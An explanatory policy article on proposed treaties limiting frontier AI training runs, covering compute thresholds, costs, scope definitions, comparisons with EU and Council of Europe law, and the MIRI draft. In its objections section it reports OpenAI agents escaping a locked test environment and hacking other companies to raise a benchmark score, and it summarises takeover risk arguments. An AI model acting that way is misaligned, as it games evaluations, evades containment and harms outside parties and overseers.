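# Treaties limiting only frontier AI training runs: how narrow they would be and how their scope would be defined

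## Training runs, computing power and frontier models

Proposed treaties on frontier AI training runs would ban or cap the largest computing jobs in artificial intelligence and leave most other AI alone. A training run is a computing process that sets or changes an AI model's internal numbers, called parameters. The most capable models come from very large runs, which a few companies carry out on tens of thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months. Supporters fear that a future run could produce a system far more capable than people, and they would rather prevent that run than try to control the resulting system. How much such a treaty would restrict depends on its scope, meaning the acts, systems and actors it covers after exemptions.

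### How developers make and use a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function, often with hundreds of billions of parameters, which start at random values. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, software feeds the model text from books, websites and computer code in small pieces called tokens, each about the length of a short word. The model predicts the next token. The software compares this prediction with the actual next token, then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this for trillions of tokens. The arithmetic needed for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in use, so training a model ten times larger on ten times as much text takes about a hundred times as much computation.

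After pre-training, a model can continue text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training covers all later training of the same model. Developers may give the model examples of good answers. They may also run it on mathematics and programming tasks, score its attempts automatically and adjust its parameters to favour whatever scored well. For years, post-training took only a small share of the total computation. OpenAI relied heavily on it for GPT-5 in 2025, and Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that GPT-5 took less computation to train than the older GPT-4.5.

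Inference means running the trained model to get answers or actions from it, without changing its parameters. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, but a popular model gives a great many answers, and a model that writes out long reasoning before each answer uses far more computation per question. Inference and training also overlap, because in post-training developers run the model to produce the attempts they score.

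The training run that produces a released model is one of many. Developers first test methods in smaller experiments, and this kind of research and development accounts for most of AI companies' spending on computation, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### FLOP and powers of ten

Engineers measure the work in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it. FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second, and a slow chip can do the same total work as a fast one if it runs for longer. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in the number format common in training. Analysts often express a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents.

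The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. Adding one to the exponent multiplies the total by ten, which makes the numbers easy to misjudge. A run of 10^24 FLOP uses 1 per cent as much computation as a run of 10^26 FLOP, and a run of 10^22 FLOP uses 0.01 per cent as much.

According to *Thomson* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, training the larger version took about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP and about 88,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA B200s, which are newer and faster than H100s. The table scales that run up and down in proportion and assumes a price of $3 per chip-hour.

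| Training compute | Chip time | One way to do it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 1,900 hours | 8 chips for 10 days | $6,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 190,000 hours | 1,000 chips for 8 days | $600,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 19 million hours | 10,000 chips for 80 days | $60 million |

These estimates are optimistic. The FLOP count for Thomson is based on how efficiently the chips ran when the developers trained a smaller model. If they ran at 30 per cent of their top speed, a more cautious assumption, the same chip time produced less than half as many FLOP, and every time and cost in the table roughly doubles. The price is also a guess, though a plausible one. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, puts the capital cost of a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3 billion to $5 billion. Spread over four years of constant use, that is roughly $0.90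 to $1.40 per chip-hour, excluding electricity, staff and profit.

A university department could pay for the smallest run in the table, and a modest start-up could pay for the middle one. Only a rich company or a government could afford the largest.

### The largest runs in late 2026

Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's AI company (now SpaceXAI), had the largest training run in Epoch AI's public summary of its data, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Larger runs have probably followed. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest run of late 2026 would exceed 10^27 FLOP.

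A statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives some reason to doubt the extrapolation. On 4 December 2026 he said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that had pushed the frontier of capability. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes post-training. The statement allows for exceptions, however, and a reply under that post points out that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

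Nobody outside the companies can settle this, because large developers generally keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that they could publish the figures immediately. Outsiders currently estimate training compute from chip counts, training times, leaks and test scores. Epoch AI considers its most confident estimates accurate to within a factor of three in either direction, and its most speculative ones to within a factor of thirty. An error that large could make a run well under a legal limit appear far over it, or the reverse.

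*Sovereign by necessity?* puts the cost of individual training programmes at the 2026 frontier in the hundreds of millions of dollars, based partly on a consultancy's estimate, and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch AI's data and finds that the most expensive run to date cost hundreds of millions, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. The table's method gives about $290 million for a run the size of Grok 4's, which is consistent with both estimates. These costs are small compared with the companies' total spending. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

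The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips. If the whole site worked on one training run at 40 per cent of top speed, it would complete 10^26 FLOP in about two days. In practice, its owner, SpaceXAI, shares it with Anthropic and two smaller companies, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Developers could also spread a run over a longer period, but Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense.

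OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI stand out for how much computing capacity they use, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates. All five are American companies or belong to one. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity installed since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Huawei's big data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. The United States and China together account for nearly all the training compute that Poleg could attribute to a place in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*.

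The number of developers that could carry out a very large run is harder to estimate and depends heavily on the run's size. In the middle of 2025, a list by Epoch AI had 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, from seven American developers, three Chinese, one French (Mistral) and one Saudi (Aramco). Only two of the models were estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP. That level has since become much easier to reach. At the cluster prices above, 10,000 current chips cost $300 million to $500 million, which many large companies and most governments can afford, provided somebody will sell them the chips. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in forty days takes about 100,000 chips, and probably only the five American developers and at most a handful of others, chiefly Chinese, could carry it out.

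### Why developers keep adding compute

Developers spend this much because larger training runs have produced better models. A model with more parameters can represent finer patterns, and more text gives it more patterns to learn. Researchers found that the improvement follows a regular curve, which they called a scaling law, with every tenfold increase in compute cutting the model's prediction error by about the same proportion. OpenAI researchers measured that proportion at about 11 per cent in 2020. Small drops in error have accompanied large gains in what models can do, from writing passable sentences to writing working software. The curve also let companies forecast roughly how much a bigger run would improve a model before paying for it.

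Models trained with more compute still strongly tend to be more capable, but the link has weakened. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that reports of poor returns from larger pre-training runs began in late 2024, and that the disappointing reception of GPT-4.5 a few months later seemed to confirm them. GPT-5 then performed better with less compute. McCandlish credits much of Anthropic's recent improvement to better algorithms as well as added compute, and still calls compute an important foundation. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data, has historically lowered the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of roughly two to six a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

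"Frontier model" usually means a general model at or near the highest capability reached at a given date. Epoch AI's database instead defines it as a model among the top five by training compute at its release. The two definitions used to cover mostly the same models, but they can now differ. For example, a Claude model that leads on capability with less than 10^26 FLOP can meet the first definition and fail the second. A treaty that aims to limit capability but measures compute may therefore not cover exactly the models it is meant to limit.

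### Superintelligence and the case for stopping short of it

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are among those who want to prevent its development for now. Supporters of a ban argue that developers do not know how to make such a system reliably do what they intend, and that a system more capable than its overseers could resist correction. They argue that the result could be human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Some also fear the power it would give to whichever company or state controlled it. Other experts dispute the danger. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, considers fears of an AI takeover badly overblown, and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades as a normal technology that people can govern by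 familiar means. Others accept some risk but still oppose a ban because it would delay medical and scientific benefits or give an advantage to whoever broke it.

### What a drafter must decide

Anyone drafting a treaty to address the worry about superintelligence has to answer five questions, and the answers together define the treaty's scope.

- Which act does the treaty ban? It could forbid the creation of superintelligence by any route, or any training run above a certain size. A ban on large runs must also settle whether post-training counts, and whether the offence lies in starting the run or in finishing it.
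- What do inspectors measure? Training compute is one candidate. Others are the model's performance on tests, the number of chips in one place, and the money spent.
- Where does the line lie? A limit of 10^24 FLOP would reach start-ups with a million dollars to spend, while a limit of 10^26 would have missed most of the Claude models of 2026.
- What is exempt? A drafter might want to spare weather forecasting, drug discovery, safety research or models that already exist, and each exemption is also a place to hide a forbidden run.
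- Who is bound? States sign treaties, but companies do most of the training, sometimes in data centres that belong to a competitor or stand in another country. The text has to reach them through national law, and it has to deal with governments' own military projects and with states that never sign.

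## Deciding how much of AI a treaty should cover

One treaty could try to cover all AI that might do harm. The European Union's AI Act, a law, and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty, come close to that scope. Both deal mainly with how people use AI and with its effects on others. A training-run treaty would cover an earlier step, the making of a few very large models, and would leave out most of what the other two regulate.

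### Two general instruments and four cases

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, to companies in the EU and to foreign ones that sell there. How strict it is depends mostly on what a system is for. It bans a short list of practices, such as some kinds of "social scoring", in which an organisation rates people by their behaviour and treats them worse for it. High-risk uses are legal, but the maker must assess the risks, check the quality of the data, keep records and make sure that a person can oversee the system. *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a European Parliament press release on changes to the law, lists employment, education, law enforcement and border management among the high-risk areas. Makers of chatbots and synthetic images have a lighter duty to disclose that AI is involved.

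A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can do a wide range of tasks. Developers must document these models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful ones must also test for serious risks and reduce them.

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, wrote its convention in much more general terms. States that ratify it must keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout a system's life, through laws or other measures of their choice. They must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private actors, each state chooses between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles and Ukraine chose other measures,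 according to declarations in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. The EU will rely on the AI Act.

| Case | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention | Training-run treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | Legal, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Covers public employers; each state decides how to handle private ones | No rule |
| Nudification app | Illegal to sell or to use | General duties to protect dignity and rights | No rule |
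| Chatbot | Must tell users that it is AI | Each state decides what transparency to require | Existing one keeps running; a much larger successor may be illegal |
| Frontier run | No limit on size | Mostly exempt before release | Banned or capped |

A treaty limited to frontier training runs would not regulate AI tools that companies use to rank job applicants. Such a tool may run on a small model that the treaty doesn't cover. If it runs on a large one, the treaty would apply to the training of that model but not to the tool's unfair rejections. The EU's duties for these tools were due to start in August 2026, but the final amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Parliament had proposed.

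A training-run treaty forbids making certain models but does not regulate what people do with the permitted ones. The EU's ban on nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, does the reverse. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban to the AI Act, forbids companies to sell a system intended to make such images, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. It also forbids people to use a system for this purpose, but it expressly leaves developers free to build the underlying ability to generate images.

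In August 2026, the EU's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act, and chatbots had to start identifying themselves as AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Both general instruments regulate a frontier run much less than its size might suggest. The AI Act does not apply to research and development until a company sells a system or puts it into service, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 25* explains. As a partial exception, a developer that expects a model to count among the most powerful must notify the Commission, even if training is still under way, but the Act does not limit the size of the run.

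The convention exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. It also excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, criticises the security clause as a "blanket exemption". These exemptions leave out little that concerns somebody worried about discrimination by a welfare office, but most of what concerns somebody worried about superintelligence, because that danger could arise inside a company before release or inside a military project.

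### Four meanings of "narrow"

A treaty can be narrow in the number of runs it covers, the number of actors it binds, the kinds of conduct it regulates, or how much inspectors and officials intrude on those actors. Advocates and critics often switch between these meanings. A treaty can be narrow in one sense and broad in another, as in a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe.

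MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, published in November 2025, gives three limits. Developers may not train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, may not spend more than 10^23 FLOP on post-training, and must submit to monitoring above 10^22 FLOP. These limits cover a small part of what people do on computers, but many more training runs than a treaty that starts at 10^26 FLOP. At the prices in the earlier table, a run costs about $600,000 at the threshold for prohibition and about $6,000 at the threshold for monitoring. The larger Thomson model, at 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, is under the general limit but would still need official approval.

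The number of organisations that could break a treaty's rule is a more useful count than the number of parties to it. MIRI's agreement would begin with two parties, the United States and China, but each would have to bind every company, university and government agency on its territory. The five large American developers and a handful of others could carry out a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A run of 10^24 FLOP is within reach of anyone who has access to the chips and as much money as a house costs in an expensive city.

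A treaty can regulate only the training of AI systems, or it can also cover other conduct, such as their use. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an early draft text, covers both development and use. Anyone developing or using a system between its lower "Danger Threshold" and its upper "Moratorium Threshold" would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and information security.

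MIRI's draft would allow very intrusive oversight. A developer planning a monitored run would give an international body its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run on site, so a Chinese official could stop an American university from starting an experiment that costs a few thousand dollars. During training, the body could examine the model and pause the run. The draft also requires states to put fairly small clusters of chips under supervision and to restrict some AI research. As a last resort, it allows military attacks on facilities that are developing superintelligence.

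How deep a treaty goes depends partly on its purpose. A law on hiring tools does most of its good even if one employer in ten ignores it, but a ban on superintelligence fails if a single developer builds it. A treaty meant to prevent a single disastrous event therefore needs nearly complete compliance, and states will not simply trust one another to comply.

Other drafts are less intrusive. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023, then proposes a "conditional" treaty that would permit development above a compute threshold, subject to audit. A network of government AI safety institutes would audit the models, security and management, and could pause work if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty would ideally cover public and private, civilian and military models, according to *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a forum post on the same proposal.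 Two treaties could therefore set the same threshold in FLOP but differ greatly in what they require of developers above it.

### The case for a narrow treaty

Supporters argue first that inspectors would have few places to watch. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, that one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines needed to make them, and that NVIDIA produces most of the leading designs. The data centres involved use as much power as small cities, and the Federation of American Scientists tracked the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using freely available satellite images.

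These facts make it plausible that states could find the large sites. Inspectors would have only a few buildings to visit, but they would need to go inside to learn what the chips are doing, because companies use the same hardware for training and inference, often in the same building. Having few sites to inspect also depends on a high compute threshold. At 10^24 FLOP, there would be so many more sites to monitor that most of the advantage would disappear.

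Rivals can also agree to a training limit without sharing values, because a limit in FLOP requires no common view of speech, privacy or democracy. The Council of Europe convention, by contrast, calls on states to protect fair access to public debate and people's ability to form opinions freely, which would be hard for China's government to accept. China's absence from the convention so far is little evidence that it objects, since it took no part in the negotiations and could apply to join only after the convention enters into force. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, goes further and argues that the two countries could make a pact on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes without trusting each other.

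The limit would still not be neutral between the United States and China. The United States has received far more of the world's recent AI computing capacity than China, and its best models are ahead. If both countries stopped training well below today's largest runs, each would keep the models it has and the United States would keep its lead. If the cap allowed runs as large as the biggest American ones so far, Chinese developers could catch up while American ones stood still. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to use the threat of "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. The United States could be just as unwilling to give up its lead. The treaty may avoid a dispute over values, but the two countries would still disagree over their relative power,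 which would depend partly on where the cap is set.

Under a treaty limited to frontier training, people could still legally use current models and developers could still make specialised ones. MIRI's draft protects work on medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation, and lets the international body authorise some specialised runs above the limit, for instance for medicine or safety. This leaves businesses that only use AI largely free. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the same argument in the debate over domestic law, that rules on models put the burden on a few developers and let everyone else use the technology as they see fit. But much useful AI now consists of applications that improve when the general models behind them do, so the treaty would protect present uses much better than future ones.

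The last argument for a narrow treaty is that it should be quicker to negotiate than one that covers policing, schools, elections and employment. The Council of Europe convention is weaker evidence for this than one might expect. Governments finished the text in about two years by keeping the duties general, letting states choose how to cover private companies and exempting defence. Ratification has been slower. By October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, before it enters into force, according to the personal website of Alain Berset, the organisation's secretary general.

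A treaty limited to training runs would cover fewer topics, but it would have to be specific about them. Negotiators might have fewer disputes to resolve, but they would still have to settle what may be the hardest one, how foreign inspectors enter a company's data centre and what they may copy there. No existing AI agreement offers a model for this. MIRI itself expects several stages, beginning with domestic tracking of chips and secure communication between officials, followed by notice of large runs and joint tests of inspection methods.

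### Objections and replies

Some critics object that the treaty would do nothing for people whom AI is harming now, such as an applicant rejected by a biased program or a schoolgirl whose classmates circulate a fake nude of her. Defenders reply that states can deal with these harms at home. France can ban nudification apps in France without China's consent, but it cannot protect itself by domestic law from a superintelligence built elsewhere. Other lawmaking has also continued. A Hoover Institution (2026) paper counts some 370 AI-related measures introduced in American state legislatures in 2026. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which considers only frontier models, also says that other forms of AI and their governance matter. The defenders' division of labour is sound, but it assumes that governments have enough time and political will for both jobs,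 and a difficult treaty could use up a lot of each.

The treaty would also do little about the use of powerful models that already exist, and events in 2026 strengthened this objection. In April, Anthropic kept its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A ban on future training runs would not have stopped a model that OpenAI had already trained.

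Supporters of a training-only treaty answer that more capable models would do more harm than existing ones, and that preventing the next generation is worthwhile even if the present one needs other rules. That is reasonable, but it concedes that limits on training don't address existing models. A drafter who worries about cyberattacks by those models also has to regulate their use, or leave that to national law.

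Stopping progress would also do harm. If medical advances were delayed for long, some people would die of diseases that a better system might have helped to cure. Even a brief interruption can be disruptive. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence, and Anthropic concluded that it had to switch the models off for everyone. The public could not use Fable 5 for 18 days. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) uses the episode to argue for standard security evaluations and remedies in proportion to the problem.

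A training-run treaty would spare users that kind of shock, since existing models would stay in service. The longer delay is harder to weigh, because waiting fifteen years for a safer superintelligence is plainly worthwhile if superintelligence is likely to kill everyone, but a serious loss if the danger is negligible. People who disagree about the treaty usually disagree about how likely that outcome is, and no experiment has settled it. The conditional treaty is meant to avoid the choice by letting development continue until auditors find a reason to stop, but this works only if they can recognise a dangerous model in time.

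Important states might also refuse to join. Critics of a moratorium see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, describes this argument and replies that racing is not always the best strategy. Whether it is depends largely on how a state ranks the possible outcomes. In the table, a higher score is better for the state concerned.

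| How the state sees the race | Both pause | It races alone | Both race | It pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Trust dilemma | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A state in a prisoner's dilemma gains a point by racing, whether its rival pauses or races, so it will race. A state in a trust dilemma prefers to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races. If it thinks the rival will pause with probability *p*, its expected score is 4*p* + (1 − *p*) for pausing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) for racing, so pausing is better when *p* is above one half. If pausing alone would be a disaster, with a score of −7 instead of 1, pausing is better only when the state is more than 90 per cent sure that its rival will pause.

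The two rows differ only in whether winning the race alone is better than a joint pause. Miotti argues that it is not, since no country benefits from building something that could overpower its own security forces. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) also concludes that mutual restraint is the rational choice for the United States and China. But leaders who think their own engineers could control a superintelligence will still see a prisoner's dilemma. Even leaders who fear superintelligence will want strong evidence that the other side has stopped, so a treaty with a narrow subject tends to need deep inspection.

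*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends limited military action against states that stay outside a ban, and cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons. Striking a data centre in a country that has them would be far more dangerous, so the threat of a strike would be harder to believe. Force might deter a small state from hosting a forbidden run, but it would be of little use if China or the United States declined to join.

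Finally, a treaty that covers few training runs today may need to cover many later. If algorithmic progress kept reducing the compute needed for a given capability two- to sixfold a year, as it has in the past, a capability that now needs 10^26 FLOP would need only 10^24 after about two and a half to six and a half years. The training run would then cost a hundredth as much, even if chips became no cheaper. A treaty with a fixed compute threshold would permit dangerous runs by then, and one that lowered its threshold to match would cover start-ups and universities.

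Miotti takes this as a reason to act quickly, before monitoring becomes impossible. MIRI would let officials lower the limits and would restrict research that makes training cheaper, which might slow the trend but would widen the treaty further. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) say they believe the MIRI proposal would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but accept that new methods could weaken it. This objection weakens the case for a permanently narrow treaty more than the others do, but it is less damaging to a treaty meant to gain a few years.

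### Who wants what in 2026

Much of the public support for slowing AI is not support for a cap on training runs. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It does not mention a treaty or any measure of computation. Its signatories include leading AI scientists; Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

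Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants an international agreement to include that prohibition, with possible export controls and sanctions against anyone outside the agreement who tries to build superintelligence. *Persuasion*, an online magazine, published the essay in June 2026. Miotti counts more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada who warn of an extinction-level threat and want binding limits. The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, does not think people can prevent superintelligence forever and proposes delaying it until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

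Staff at the AI companies have asked for less. More than 1,200 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), but they don't specify when those tools should be used. OpenAI took a similar position in a response that thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that the world may at some point need to pace AI progress and offering to help develop the mechanisms. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said after the July hacking incident that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

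Opponents of a pause include people who want strong rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposes a general pause but set out a legislative plan for frontier companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Rasser wants better evaluation and quicker, milder remedies. People who regard AI as a normal technology see no need for a special treaty. Most Americans would probably like a slower pace. In an Associated Press-NORC poll cited in josefely's *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. The question did not mention treaties, and some who said "too fast" may care more about jobs or electricity bills than about superintelligence.

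In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), Martin and Kelly argue that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Their model covers both development and deployment, so it is broader than a limit on training.

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have talked about AI but have not negotiated a limit on frontier training runs in public. Before a dialogue between them planned for September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged officials to discuss the loss of control over advanced models but warned against expecting a treaty. After a summit that month, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the Axios report *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

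Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, but none of the reported commitments limits training. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

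## Wording the ban and its exemptions

The published treaty drafts forbid states to build superintelligence and add a second rule about something inspectors can check, usually the amount of computation. They add the second rule because, under the ban alone, each government would judge for itself whether its projects were covered, and might learn the answer only when a project succeeded. The wording of both rules and their exceptions determines which training runs would be legal.

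### Three definitions of superintelligence

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with "human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks", and superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance "in most or all domains". Their treaty would require states to prohibit the development and use of both, along with any other "highly dangerous" AI.

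The treaty text doesn't specify whether "human level" means the level of an average adult or an expert. If it means an average adult, developers have already built what the text forbids. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) counts OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, both from 2024, as roughly human-level at general tasks. A government that took this part of the treaty literally would have to switch off most chatbots, perhaps including small ones far below any compute limit.

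Aguirre is a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology. He considers "human level" a poor yardstick because people differ widely and AI is far ahead of them at some tasks and behind at others. He instead looks for three properties together. A system has high autonomy if it can carry out long tasks without much supervision, high generality if it can do many kinds of task, including some outside its training, and high intelligence if it matches human experts at whatever it does best. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in this sense but narrow and passive. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and GPT-4 was general but neither autonomous nor expert. Full AGI combines all three properties at the level of the best people or above. Superintelligence goes far beyond that and outperforms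 even large groups of experts.

This scheme helps a government decide which systems it can exempt. It works less well for the most capable systems, because a system counts as autonomous if somebody can easily make it autonomous. Developers routinely turn chatbots into agents by adding ordinary software around them. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Almost any leading general model would probably soon have all three properties.

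In *How to not build AGI* (2025), a chapter of the same essay, Aguirre wants definitions "as crisp as possible" for anything that governments prohibit outright, so the three properties govern only liability and licensing. The ban on superintelligence consists of a cap of 10^27 FLOP on training and another on how fast a system runs. This wording is still ambiguous, because a table in the essay prohibits "any model that also exceeds" either cap, and "also" could mean that the model must have the three properties as well. The main text, however, applies the caps to every AI model, so a weather model that exceeded either one would be illegal too.

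MIRI's November 2025 draft defines superintelligence as any AI whose cognitive performance is so far above ours that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft, call this an operational definition, but the only conclusive test would be the destruction of humanity. "Could" is also unclear, because a model might be able to do it with internet access and money to hire a laboratory, but not on an isolated computer. Better defences against epidemics might take a system out of the definition without any change to the system itself. The definition does at least name what the treaty's supporters fear, and it leaves out a system that excels only at mathematics.

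Some proposals do not include a definition. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes one that would prohibit all development above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and another that would prohibit it above a level of "unacceptable risk" until adequate safeguards exist. Anyone can apply the compute threshold, although it may be set at the wrong level. The "unacceptable risk" standard largely avoids that problem, but developers would have to wait for someone to interpret it.

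### Why inspectors cannot test for superintelligence in advance

Before a training run starts, inspectors can check the code, the data and the planned amount of computation, but they cannot test the model's abilities because its parameters are still random numbers. Developers can forecast some test scores from smaller models, and the European Commission invites them to submit such forecasts as evidence in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). However, no test score marks the point at which an AI could destroy humanity, and researchers have never had such a system to calibrate one against. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they settled for limiting computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training.

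Testing the finished model would be easier, but by then the developer has a file that a thief could copy. If the model is dangerous in use, the treaty must also control inference wherever the file might run. The MIRI draft lets its international body examine the model during a monitored training run and pause it. This would help if abilities grew gradually and the developer had declared the run.

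Because of this uncertainty, Article I of the draft covers more than the final step. States may not develop superintelligence or seek to do so "by any means", and may not permit activities that "materially advance" toward it. Scher and colleagues contrast this with the international ban on blinding laser weapons, which covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. A ban worded like that would not cover a superintelligence created by accident.

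### Presuming the developer's aim

Whether a company is seeking to build superintelligence depends partly on its intention, which is hard to prove if the company says it is building something else, such as a better office assistant. Article II of the MIRI draft removes the need to prove intention by stating that AI development that breaks the limits in Article IV without the international body's explicit authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". *Article II*, a version of the same text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains the same clause.

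There is a reasonable case for enforcing the ban without requiring proof of intent. Developers would know the limits in advance and could apply for permission. Few would pass 10^24 FLOP by mistake, since such a run costs several hundred thousand dollars and needs many chips. If other states had to prove intent before acting, a determined violator might finish training first.

But the presumption in this clause will sometimes be false. A company that trains an enormous weather model without permission breaks the limit but is not trying to build superintelligence. Article IV already prohibits the run whatever its purpose, so the presumption only adds a more serious accusation. Police can likewise stop a driver for doing 150 kilometres an hour without presuming that the driver was trying to kill somebody.

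The clause may also cover much smaller runs than intended. It refers to "the limits described in Article IV", which contains both the prohibition above 10^24 FLOP and the duty to report and get approval above 10^22. If the reporting level counts as a limit, a doctoral student who forgets to declare a $12,000 experiment would be presumed to be trying to build something that could end humanity. Naming the prohibition threshold in the clause would prevent this.

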